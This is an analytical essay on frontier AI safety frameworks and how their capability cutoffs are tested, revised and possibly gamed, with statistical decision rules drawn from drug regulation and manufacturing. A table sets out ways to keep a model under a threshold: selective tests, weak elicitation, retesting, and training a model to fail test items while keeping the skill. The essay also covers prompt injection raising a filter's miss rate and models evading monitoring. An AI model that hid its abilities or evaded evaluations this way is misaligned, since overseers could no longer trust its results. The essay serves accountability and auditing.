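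On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment and to better reflect what future models can do. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from research to release, but it does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December.

### Fixed rules or argued judgment

Anthropic's main argument against preset tests is that they become outdated, and the Opus 4.6 case supports this. The model scored 47.2% on the old coding test, just under the 50% cutoff, when Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that the model could do the work of a junior researcher. A company bound by the old test would have concluded that the model was below the cutoff and had less reason to worry.

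But a developer can replace an ageing test and still avoid deciding what a score means after seeing it, if it names the new test and the cutoff before testing the next model. Anthropic did this for its virology trial of Opus 4.5.

The argument that nobody can calculate an exact buffer is also correct. METR had unusually good access and still could not say whether Anthropic's acceleration was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Engineers who don't know the size of an error usually leave a larger margin, but Anthropic responded by removing the number. Still, a number doesn't guarantee agreement. The automated-research threshold is set at a doubling, and well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it.

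Critics worry more about the effect on Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that language and turned many of the stricter safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses.

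Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones, but he concedes that people could easily have thought it was more binding. A commenter on the piece recalls Anthropic employees saying explicitly that the policy was a commitment and that people should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses the company of abandoning many of its earlier commitments.

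Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later warmed to it. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it won't follow. They like the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The reports also cover some of the models it uses only internally. They worry that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

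Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they had established that a model had crossed a threshold. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its pledge to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Its policy still allowed it to pause. These cases don't support the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a company with discretion will always use it to carry on.

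When companies use discretion, outsiders can't predict these decisions or show that a company has broken its word. Nobody outside Anthropic could have said in advance which results would lead to a pause, and if it had kept releasing models instead, it would have been hard to identify a rule it had broken. This matters most in a case like Opus 4.6, where the company had serious doubts, ruled in its own favour, and then retired the threshold.

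Outside review can make up for some of this, but only if reviewers can see the evidence and publish their findings. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to get a full external review of any risk report that covers a model over the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside expert would need. Anthropic and its board decide whether a report meets those conditions. This is more pressing since the November filing, in which the company declared the threshold met without saying that any particular model had crossed it.

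## Incentives to land on the right side of a cutoff

A fixed rule makes it easier to hold a company to its word, but it also gives the company a precise target. In the invented hacking test, a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves at least 20 of 40 tasks. Lowering a score from 20 to 19 saves the developer the whole cost of those safeguards, while lowering it from 12 to 11 saves nothing. Economists call this kind of cutoff a *notch*, because the cost jumps instead of rising gradually.

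These incentives can matter even when a developer is honest. Staff who believe their model is safe are more likely to look for a bug when a test puts it over the threshold than when a test puts it under. If the company rechecks only high scores, it will correct false alarms but not the results that wrongly put a model below the threshold.

The law may also give developers a reason to keep cutoffs vague, because an exact cutoff makes it easier to prove that a developer violated its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each such violation, although it is unclear what counts as one.

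### Seven routes and the records that would expose them

A developer that wanted to stay below a cutoff could do so in several ways:

| Route | How it works | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Use tests the model does badly on and drop the others | A dated list of planned tests, with results for every test the company ran |
| Limiting elicitation | Use plain prompts, an old scaffold or a small token budget | Scores at several budgets, and the setup the company used for its advertised benchmarks |
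| Retesting | Run the test again after a high score and keep the lower one | An automatic log of every run, including abandoned ones |
| Picking the snapshot | Test a weaker copy of the model than the one it releases | Scores for all snapshots, and a digital fingerprint of the tested and released copies |
| Timing the release | Test early in training, or release before a slow test finishes | Dates for each test, the end of training, the first internal use and the release |
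| Training on the metric | Train the model to fail the test questions without removing the underlying skill | The training data, and scores on new questions that the training team has never seen |
| Revising the cutoff | Move the line when a model gets close to it | A change log with reasons, and the model's result under the old rule |

Some actions that move a score to the right side of a cutoff can be good practice. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data lowers its biology scores and makes the model safer. If the knowledge is really gone, the model should also score lower on new questions about the same skill. A developer should rerun a test if the server crashed halfway through, and a log would show whether the developer also reruns crashed tests when the score is low.

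The temptation to hold a model back also depends on the test. Anthropic took its 42 coding problems from a benchmark that companies quote in their advertising, so a developer that held its model back on the whole benchmark would also make its product look worse. No company advertises that its model is good at assembling viruses, so the commercial pressure on tests of that skill is mostly towards a low score.

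Most of these records stay inside the company. Hiring an outside tester does not automatically fix this, because the developer may control what the tester sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The paper recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and says auditors should be able to choose their own metrics.

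### Testing until the model passes

Retesting is the easiest route to put numbers on. Suppose a developer runs a 42-task test with a cutoff of 50%, using fresh tasks each time, and reports only the lowest score. The chance of at least one pass follows the same formula as the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. With the single-run chances from the pass curve for 42 tasks, it gives:

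| True success rate | One run | Lowest of two | Lowest of three | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| 55% | 31% | 52% | 67% | 84% |
| 60% | 12% | 23% | 32% | 48% |
| 65% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 15% |

A model exactly at the cutoff is almost certain to pass at least one of five runs. A model with a true rate of 60% would fail a single run about seven times out of eight, but it would pass at least one of five runs nearly half the time.

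The reported score will also look reassuring, because the lowest of five scores for the model exactly at the cutoff averages about 41%, nine points below the cutoff. A developer that stops at the first score below the cutoff will run the test fewer than two times on average, and each decision to retest may seem reasonable at the time. Raghavan and Kim describe hiring software developers who do something similar, retraining a model until its impact ratio clears 80%.

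Reusing the same 42 tasks helps only a little, because an unlucky choice of tasks then affects every run. With Miller's spread of task difficulty, the model at the cutoff would still pass about 92% of the time.

Extra runs can make the test much better if the developer averages the results, or nearly useless if it reports only the lowest score. With five sets of fresh tasks, a model with a true rate of 55% would pass only about 8% of the time under averaging, compared with 84% when the developer reports the lowest score. A reader who sees one score can't tell which method the developer used.

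### Selective testing on a public leaderboard

The best-known evidence of selective testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where companies want high scores. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

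Even if 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. In practice some versions are better than others, and finding them is a normal part of making a product, as LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, argued in its reply. LMArena also said that companies could submit as many versions as they liked, and it disputed several of the paper's figures.

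LMArena is right that choosing the version people prefer isn't cheating, but the score that led a company to choose a version will tend to be too high until enough people have voted on that version again. A simpler problem with Llama 4 was that the version Meta entered on the leaderboard had been tuned for conversation and was different from the one the public could download. LMArena said this was not what it expected of companies and changed its rules.

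So AI companies do select among results when a number matters commercially, but that is not evidence that any of them has pushed a safety score down. None of the decisions about Opus 4, Opus 4.6 or Astra shows a company deliberately doing this, and some of Anthropic's practices have the opposite effect, such as reporting the highest score from any snapshot on its automated biology tests. This is only modest reassurance, because a discarded run doesn't appear in a system card unless the company chooses to mention it.

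### Looking for a pile-up below the line

In other fields, investigators can sometimes detect manipulation without seeing anyone's records. If people can adjust a number and benefit from being on one side of a limit, too many cases will fall just on that side and too few just on the other, a pattern economists call *bunching*. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee et al., 2019) estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks on New York's high school exit exams when schools graded their own students' papers.

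McCrary (2008) developed a formal test for this in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. The investigator sorts the cases into narrow bins by score, then fits a smooth curve to the height of the bins on each side of the cutoff. The test statistic is

θ = ln(f₊) − ln(f₋)

where f₊ and f₋ are the heights of the two curves where they reach the cutoff. If nobody can control their exact score, the curves should meet and θ should be close to zero. A θ several standard errors from zero suggests that somebody has been moving cases across the line.

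McCrary compared the number of results just below and just above 50% in two kinds of vote. He found no clear gap in elections to the US House of Representatives, where a candidate can't control the exact result. But he found a large one in votes on bills inside the House, where party leaders can count their supporters beforehand and avoid a vote they would narrowly lose.

There are too few AI models to detect manipulation by checking whether scores cluster just below a cutoff. Suppose 40 models take a test and their scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Only about four will score within five points of the cutoff. Without any manipulation, all four would fall below it one time in 16, so even this most suspicious result would not be significant at the 5% level.

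If developers pushed down half of the models that would otherwise have landed just above the cutoff, 75% of the models near it would be below. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a simple count, an investigator would need about 23 models near the cutoff, or about 230 in total. If developers pushed down only one in five, the investigator would need about 1,500 in total. McCrary's test generally needs even more data than a simple count because it has to estimate two curves.

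Pooling models from different companies would increase the sample, but their tests and cutoffs differ, and successive models from one company are too alike. Anthropic's scores on its coding test rose gradually over four models in a row but stayed just under the 50% cutoff. That looks a lot like bunching, but steady progress would produce the same pattern, because each model was somewhat better than the last and was tested on nearly the same problems. By the end, Anthropic had little to gain from staying under the cutoff, because the relevant security measures were already in place. It also reported that Opus 4.5 narrowly exceeded a different cutoff.

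With this few models, a complete log of test runs would be far more informative than any analysis of the published scores.

### A limit on perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a cutoff based on a very different kind of measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

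exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. The average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, is called the *loss*. The proposal concerns the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text.

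On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI backed perplexity as the shared measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

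A developer can average perplexity over a huge number of tokens, so chance matters much less than in a test with 42 tasks. OpenAI's own figures may be noisier than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company admits it had only a small amount of held-out text, meaning text the models had not trained on. Even a precise measure can be easy to manipulate, though. The proposed limit applies to models that predict text too well, so a developer would want its model to look slightly worse.

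*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to text that does occur. Auditors would easily notice this, but subtler versions probably exist. If a developer made a model give one common token a millionth of its proper probability, the loss would rise by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, each time the token appeared. If that token made up one in every 500 tokens, the average loss would rise by about 0.028.

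*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and about 0.903 for GPT-4o. If those figures use the same units as the calculation, mishandling a single token could hide the entire difference between the two models.

In Anthropic's 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it is easy to game. A developer could change its training to make the loss worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to a summary of the argument by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026).

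Another drawback is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and get feedback on the results. Kaplan's comparison uses Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

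A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of producing models that don't do what people intend. A developer could follow the rule exactly while putting its effort into whatever the rule doesn't measure.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the ratio would hold for them, especially if a cap left them with no other way to improve their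 models.

Larsen and colleagues agree that perplexity is gameable, but think a limit would be better than nothing. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety argument, because it gives auditors a concrete number to investigate. Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. It would be harder to decide what counts as gaming when a company changes its tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) or starts training for something other than predicting the next token. Both changes can affect perplexity, and a company might have good reasons for either.

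Kaplan would track pretraining loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants auditors inside companies to verify the figures. Using several measures makes it harder to escape a limit by shifting effort from one kind of training to another. But the measurements of capability and of the ability to evade monitoring depend on how hard the developer tries to elicit them, so a developer that made little effort could still report low scores.

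### When a revised cutoff is an improvement

Companies have changed many of their thresholds and tests since 2023, which an outsider could see as moving the line whenever a model gets close. A very plausible innocent explanation is that developers learned the old thresholds were in the wrong place, since nobody had experience setting them when the first frameworks came out. A company that never revised its thresholds would probably be ignoring evidence.

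Both explanations predict that companies will revise their cutoffs as models approach them. That is when a developer has the most to gain from a change, but it is also when the developer learns the most about what the cutoff really measures. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. A log helps, but companies can write plausible reasons for almost any change, so the details matter:

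- A company that is learning should sometimes make its cutoffs stricter. If every revision makes a cutoff harder to reach, that is suspicious, though a company that deliberately started with very cautious cutoffs might also revise them mostly in one direction.
- The change is more credible if the company made it before seeing the result it affects.
- The reason should rest on evidence other than the latest model's score, such as a new study of what attackers actually find difficult.
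- The company should publish results under both the old and new rules for at least one model, so that readers can see whether the change altered the verdict.

Anthropic's virology trial shows that it can be hard to judge whether incentives influenced a cutoff, even with good information. When the company lowered its cutoff from 4.5 critical failures per protocol to 1.8, its stated reason was unrelated to any model's score. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6 but did affect the verdict on the next model, Mythos Preview, though Anthropic had already published the new cutoff by then.

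All of that favours the innocent explanation. But the average number of failures had been falling from model to model before the change, so anyone following the trial could see that it would probably soon fall to 4.5. Laboratory evidence could help settle the matter. If people who follow protocols with three or four critical failures almost never produce a working virus, the old cutoff was too cautious and Anthropic was right to change it.

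## Decision rules that allow for error

A developer that has chosen a cutoff still has to decide how to compare a noisy score with it. The usual method is to check which side of the cutoff the score is on. This method treats 19 successes in 40 tasks the same as 1,900 in 4,000, although the larger test provides much stronger evidence. Other rules require a lower score to clear a model when there is less evidence.

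### Four rules and their formulas

Let p̂ be the model's score, c the cutoff and SE the standard error of the score. A developer could judge the model to be below the cutoff under any of these conditions:

- **Point estimate:** p̂ ≤ c. A score exactly at the cutoff counts as below it, as in Anthropic's coding test.
- **Confidence bound:** p̂ + k × SE ≤ c. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, k is 1.645.
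- **Probability:** the probability that the true rate is over the cutoff, given the data, is no more than some limit α. If chance errors are roughly normal and the developer starts with no opinion about the true rate, that probability is Φ((p̂ − c) / SE), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.
- **Cost:** the same probability is no more than 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the cost of a missed crossing divided by the cost of a false alarm.

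The cost rule comes from comparing two expected losses. Let q be the probability that the model is over the cutoff, M the cost of a missed crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. If the developer clears the model, it expects to lose q × M. If it adds safeguards, it expects to lose (1 − q) × F. Clearing the model is the cheaper choice when

q × M ≤ (1 − q) × F

which rearranges to

q ≤ F / (M + F) = 1 / (1 + λ)

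If a missed crossing is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should accept at most a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance that the model is over. This table shows what other cost ratios would mean for a test of 42 tasks with a 50% cutoff:

| Cost of a missed crossing, relative to a false alarm | Largest acceptable probability of being over | k | Most tasks the model may solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 21 |
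| 4 times | 20% | 0.84 | 18 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.28 | 16 |
| 19 times | 5% | 1.64 | 15 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.33 | 13 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 3.09 | 11 |

Nobody can say exactly how many times worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm, but the decision rule can work with a rough estimate. Two people who put the ratio at 19 and 99 would disagree only about models that solve 14 or 15 tasks. Moving from a ratio of 1, which treats both errors as equally bad, to a ratio of 19 makes a much bigger difference.

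### Where a cost ratio could come from

Most missed crossings would probably not lead to a catastrophe, so the expected cost of one is lower than the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unnecessary safeguards cost a developer and its users $50 million, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards adds one percentage point to the chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected cost of a missed crossing is then $2 billion, or 40 times the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and the developer should accept a probability of up to about 2.4% that the model is dangerous. If the added chance is only a tenth of a percentage point, the ratio falls to 4 and the acceptable probability rises to 20%.

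The ratio also depends on what the threshold triggers. A false alarm is less disruptive if it adds filters on biology questions than if it halts development, so the same company could reasonably use different ratios for different thresholds.

This rule requires a judgement about how much risk the company will accept, and frontier safety frameworks rarely contain one. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on how well they define that amount, and every company scored below 25%.

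xAI, which makes the Grok models, has come close to naming a ratio. Its *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes the harm done when a model refuses routine biological work as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Read as a ratio of harms, that would be 1, and xAI could clear a model that was as likely as not to be over the line. But the company may have been comparing total harms, which could be similar even if each attack were thousands of times worse than each refusal, because needless refusals are much more common than successful attacks.

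The cost rule treats every missed crossing as equally bad, whether the model's true rate is 51% or 90%. This simplification is harder to defend. A developer could instead treat a miss as worse the higher the true rate is. It would then worry less about models just over the line and more about tests that sometimes miss very capable ones.

### The rules on 582 factory measurements

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) compares the four rules for approving manufactured parts. A high score is good here, so the signs are reversed, and the buyer approves a part only if its estimated capability index is at least the required value plus k standard errors.

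All four rules have this form and differ only in how the buyer chooses k. Under the normal approximation, a one-sided 95% confidence bound, a 5% limit on the probability of failure and a cost ratio of 19 are the same rule. Using the point estimate sets k to zero, so a developer that does this acts as though both errors were equally serious. For safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, Jiang and Yang suggest a cost ratio of at least 20.

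They applied the rules to the 880 part dimensions from their earlier study, each measured 32 times. For 582 of these, the measurements were roughly normal:

| Rule | Dimensions approved, of 582 |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | 291 |
| Cost ratio of 2 | 285 |
| Cost ratio of 10 | 267 |
| Cost ratio of 20 | 251 |
| Cost ratio of 50 | 245 |

At a ratio of 20, the buyer would reject 40 dimensions that it would otherwise have approved, nearly all of them close to the cutoff. It would still approve the clearly good dimensions, and would approve none that it would otherwise have rejected.

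Jiang and Yang estimate that the cost rule reduced the expected loss by 65% at this ratio. Nobody knows which dimensions were really below the cutoff, so they calculated the loss from the same failure probabilities that the rule used to make its decisions. The 65% is less impressive than it looks, because the rule was designed to minimise that loss and was bound to do well on this measure.

Their simulations avoid this problem because the true index is known. In one table, the loss falls by 93% at a ratio of 20 for a process exactly at the cutoff. But the table counts approving that process as a mistake, even though it is good enough by the paper's own definition. The result therefore describes a process slightly below the cutoff, where the rule helps most. For a process slightly above the cutoff, the same caution produces more wrongful rejections.

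The probability and cost rules also depend on what the buyer or developer believed before the test. The formula with Φ treats all true rates as equally likely, which is a strange assumption about a new model whose predecessor was already close to the cutoff. If other evidence made it three times as likely that a model was over the cutoff as under it, a calculated probability of 4% would become about 11%. A confidence bound doesn't require a prior belief, but it guarantees only how often the method errs and doesn't give the probability that a particular model is over the cutoff.

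### Reversing the burden of proof

A developer that borrowed the significance test from hiring law would assume its model was below the cutoff until the data showed otherwise. It could instead start by assuming that the model is over. In practice, it would clear the model only when the upper confidence bound falls below the cutoff. In the invented test with 40 hacking tasks and a 50% cutoff, the two approaches work out like this:

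- If the developer assumes the model is below the cutoff, it adds safeguards only when the model solves 26 tasks or more.
- If the developer assumes the model is over the cutoff, it clears the model only when the model solves 14 tasks or fewer.

Any score from 15 to 25 leaves the starting assumption in place, whichever it was. The invented model solved 18, so the verdict depends entirely on who has to prove what. (Anthropic's policy put the burden on the company when it assessed Opus 4, though in words and without a formula.)

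The reversal also changes what a developer gains from a small test. If a model counts as safe until proven dangerous, using fewer tasks makes proof of danger less likely. Raghavan and Kim described how hiring-software developers could exploit the same effect by choosing a smaller dataset. If the model counts as dangerous until proven safe, a small test usually can't clear it. With a cutoff of 50%, even failing all four tasks on a four-task test would not be enough, because a model exactly at the cutoff would fail all four about 6% of the time.

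### Opposite verdicts for two similar models

On Anthropic's 2025 coding test of 42 problems, Opus 4 solved 16.6 on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4. The cutoff was 50%. Applying all four rules to both models gives:

| Rule | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate no higher than 50% | 39.5%: below | 36.7%: below |
| One-sided 95% upper bound below 50% | 52%: not cleared | 49%: below |
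| At most a 5% probability of being over | 8%: not cleared | 4%: below |
| Cost rule, ratio of 19 | Not cleared | Below |
| Highest cost ratio at which the model is cleared | About 11 | About 26 |

The upper bound for Opus 4 is 39.5 + 1.645 × 7.5, or about 52%. For Sonnet 4 it is 36.7 + 1.645 × 7.4, or about 49%. This rule therefore puts two similar models on opposite sides of the threshold because their scores differ by 1.2 problems.

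These figures assume that the problems are an independent random sample of the work that matters, and that Anthropic got the models' best performance. They also assume that the ten runs gave no more information than one, as would happen if each model either always or never solved a given problem. If Miller's even spread of difficulty is closer to the truth, the bounds fall to about 48% and 45%, and both models pass. The formula is also approximate. An exact calculation needs whole numbers, and would pass a model that solved 15 problems but not one that solved 16. Sonnet 4's 15.4 falls between them.

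The confidence-bound rule moves the line from 50% to a score of about 37.7%, but it still treats models just either side of the line differently for no good reason. One could object that this makes it as arbitrary as the rule it replaces, though any rule with two verdicts has this problem, because at some score one more solved task changes the verdict.

The new line is better placed, though. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% passes 56% of the time under the point-estimate rule, but about 4% of the time if the developer clears only models that solve 15 problems or fewer. A model that scores close to 37.7% is probably below the cutoff, so an arbitrary verdict there will mostly cause false alarms rather than missed crossings.

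### xAI's 1 in 20

The framework xAI (2025) published on 30 December set two unusually clear numerical criteria for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. The first criterion tests safeguards rather than capability, but the same statistics apply.

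How many restricted queries would xAI need to try? If the true answer rate were exactly 5%, the chance of a model refusing all of n independent queries would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If the model answers none of 59 queries, xAI can be 95% confident that the model's answer rate is below 1 in 20. If the model answers one query, xAI needs 93 queries in total for the same confidence. If it answers two, xAI needs 124.

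But 59 queries are enough only if the model refuses all of them, and a model that meets the criterion could easily answer at least one. A model that answers 2% of restricted queries would refuse all 59 only about 30% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, xAI would need about 234 queries and would have to allow up to six answers.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter that screens incoming questions missed 3% of restricted biology queries. It missed 20% when the researchers used prompt injection, which hides instructions in the input to get around a safeguard. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had criticized the company for not specifying whether its 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. If the filter were the only safeguard, these results would meet the limit without jailbreaks and exceed it with them, though the model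 itself may refuse some of what the filter misses. The card also omits the number of queries in this test. xAI would have needed about 340 for a 3% miss rate to establish that the true rate is below 5%.

On MASK, two versions of Grok 4.1 also had similar scores, with dishonesty rates of 49% and 46%. With 1,000 questions, the one-sided 95% upper bounds are about 51.6% and 48.6%. Both versions meet xAI's limit of 50% under the point-estimate rule, but only the second meets it under a confidence-bound rule, because 1,000 questions are too few to confirm that a score one point below the limit is really under it.

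Neither criterion is in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026. The company now promises to apply acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security", but it gives neither the criteria nor the size of the margin. According to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, the model is below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three times the average for human experts. Readers can't check whether it is below the thresholds, because the framework has no numbers to compare its scores with.

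The same card reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology queries, again without giving the number of queries. If there were 20, the model could still answer as many as 14% of such queries. If there were 300, the rate is probably below 1%. The choice of queries may matter even more than the number. LatchBio, an outside company, tested Grok 4.6 on 46 tasks that disguised a biological hazard as ordinary research, and xAI reports that the model refused 59.2% of them. Grok 4.6 had the best balance of refusing dangerous work and completing routine work among the models LatchBio tested, but its refusal rate was far below 19 in 20.

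### How drug regulators repaired a cutoff

Regulators of generic medicines once used a rule with some of the same faults. They have to decide whether a generic delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. In a typical study, each volunteer takes both products at different times, and researchers compare the amounts absorbed.

In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied a "75/75" rule to generic drugs. At least 75% of volunteers had to absorb between 75% and 125% as much from the generic as from the original. This was easy to check, but it could not distinguish a difference between the products from ordinary variation within a person. Suppose the amount a person absorbs from the same pill typically varies by 30% from one occasion to the next. If researchers compared the original with itself, only about 46% of volunteers would fall in the required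 range, so the original would almost certainly fail the test.

The FDA also checked whether the average amounts differed significantly. On its own, that test is easier to pass with a small or careless study. The agency tried to compensate by requiring enough statistical power to detect a 20% difference, but companies still had to show similarity using a test designed to find differences.

The replacement, which the FDA statistician Donald Schuirmann championed in the 1980s, was a pair of tests that reversed the burden of proof. A company has to reject two claims, each at the 5% level: that the generic delivers 80% or less of what the original does, and that it delivers 125% or more. This is *equivalence testing*, and the procedure is called two one-sided tests. It gives the same answer as calculating a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the averages and checking whether the whole interval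 lies between 80% and 125%. The upper limit is 1 divided by the lower limit, so it doesn't matter which product goes on top of the ratio.

Suppose two studies both estimate a ratio of 95%, but the standard error of the log ratio is 0.08 in the larger study and 0.12 in the smaller one. The intervals are then roughly 83% to 108% and 78% to 116%. The generic passes in the larger study and fails in the smaller one, so a company that wants approval has a reason to recruit enough volunteers.

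The FDA kept a bright line, and an interval that extends down to 79.9% still fails. The 20% margin is a medical judgement that no statistical method could supply. But the FDA now applies the line to the interval, so weak evidence counts against the company that produced it.

An uplift trial needs only one of the two tests, because the concern is only that a model will help attackers too much. Opus 4.5's uplift ratio was 1.97. With ten people per group and the 40% spread used earlier, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that ratio is about 2.6. The measured ratio would have had to be under about 1.5 for the bound to fall below Anthropic's cutoff of 2.

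A generic drug manufacturer has an advantage over an AI developer. If its product is a faithful copy, the true ratio is close to 100%, well inside the limits, and a large enough study will almost certainly show it. A new model's true rate might be almost exactly at the cutoff, where Jiang and Yang proved that more data would never settle the verdict under a point-estimate rule. Under a confidence-bound rule, such a model usually fails no matter how many tasks the developer adds, though failing is the safer outcome.

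### Guard bands and a third verdict

Engineers have long used guard bands to allow for measurement error. If a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm wide and the gauge can be off by 0.02 mm, the inspector accepts only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less. In the 42-problem test, the k × SE in the confidence-bound rule is a guard band of about 12 points, which lowers the highest acceptable score from 50% to roughly 38%. This band covers only chance error, so a developer that suspects its elicitation is lowering the model's score by five points should widen the band by at least that much.

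A guard band needs a stated width. xAI's current framework doesn't give one for its "margin of security", so the company could choose half a point or thirty points after seeing the score.

ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts, has traditionally made measurement error count against whoever is trying to prove that a part meets or fails the specification. A supplier who says the part meets it has to show that the part is inside the limit by at least the measurement uncertainty, and a customer who wants to reject the part has to show that it is outside by the same amount. If the measurement is closer to the limit than that, neither has proved their case.

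An AI developer could use the same idea to reach one of three verdicts:

| Result | On the 42-problem test | Verdict | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound is below the cutoff | 15 or fewer solved | Below | Releases the model without the extra safeguards |
| The interval includes the cutoff | 16 to 26 solved | Not settled | Tests further and applies the safeguards provisionally |
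| The lower bound is above the cutoff | 27 or more solved | Above | Applies the safeguards |

Opus 4 would be in the middle row, and Sonnet 4 would be in the first if its 15.4 counts as 15. Their verdicts would still differ, but only between a release and a delay for more evidence, which matters less than the difference between "safe" and "dangerous".

The third verdict also directs testing to where it is most useful. Osan (2026), in *Precision follows the decision*, studied rules for releasing batches of medicine, where a laboratory measures the dose in a few tablets and releases the batch if the average and spread are acceptable. For each of 98 published batches, Osan calculated a 95% interval for the probability that a batch from the same process would pass.

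Two batches were each tested on ten tablets, but the interval for one ran from 99.3% to 100% and the interval for the other from about 7% to 100%. The first batch was far inside the limit, so ten tablets were plenty. The second was close to the limit, and Osan found that even 55 tablets would not be enough to judge a batch that close. A fixed sample size is therefore larger than clear cases need and too small for close ones. Under the American standard for these tests, a laboratory that can't accept a batch after ten tablets measures twenty more.

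A second stage of testing gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck. If the developer applies a 5% rule after 42 tasks and again after 168, a model exactly at the cutoff has about a 9% chance of being cleared at one of the two stages. Using a 2.5% rule at each stage keeps that chance below 5%.

The provisional safeguards are essential. If a developer could release a model normally while the result was "not settled", it could avoid ever reaching a verdict by running only small tests. The safeguards should stay until the developer has cleared the model. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August 2026, when it restricted the model while it gathered more evidence.

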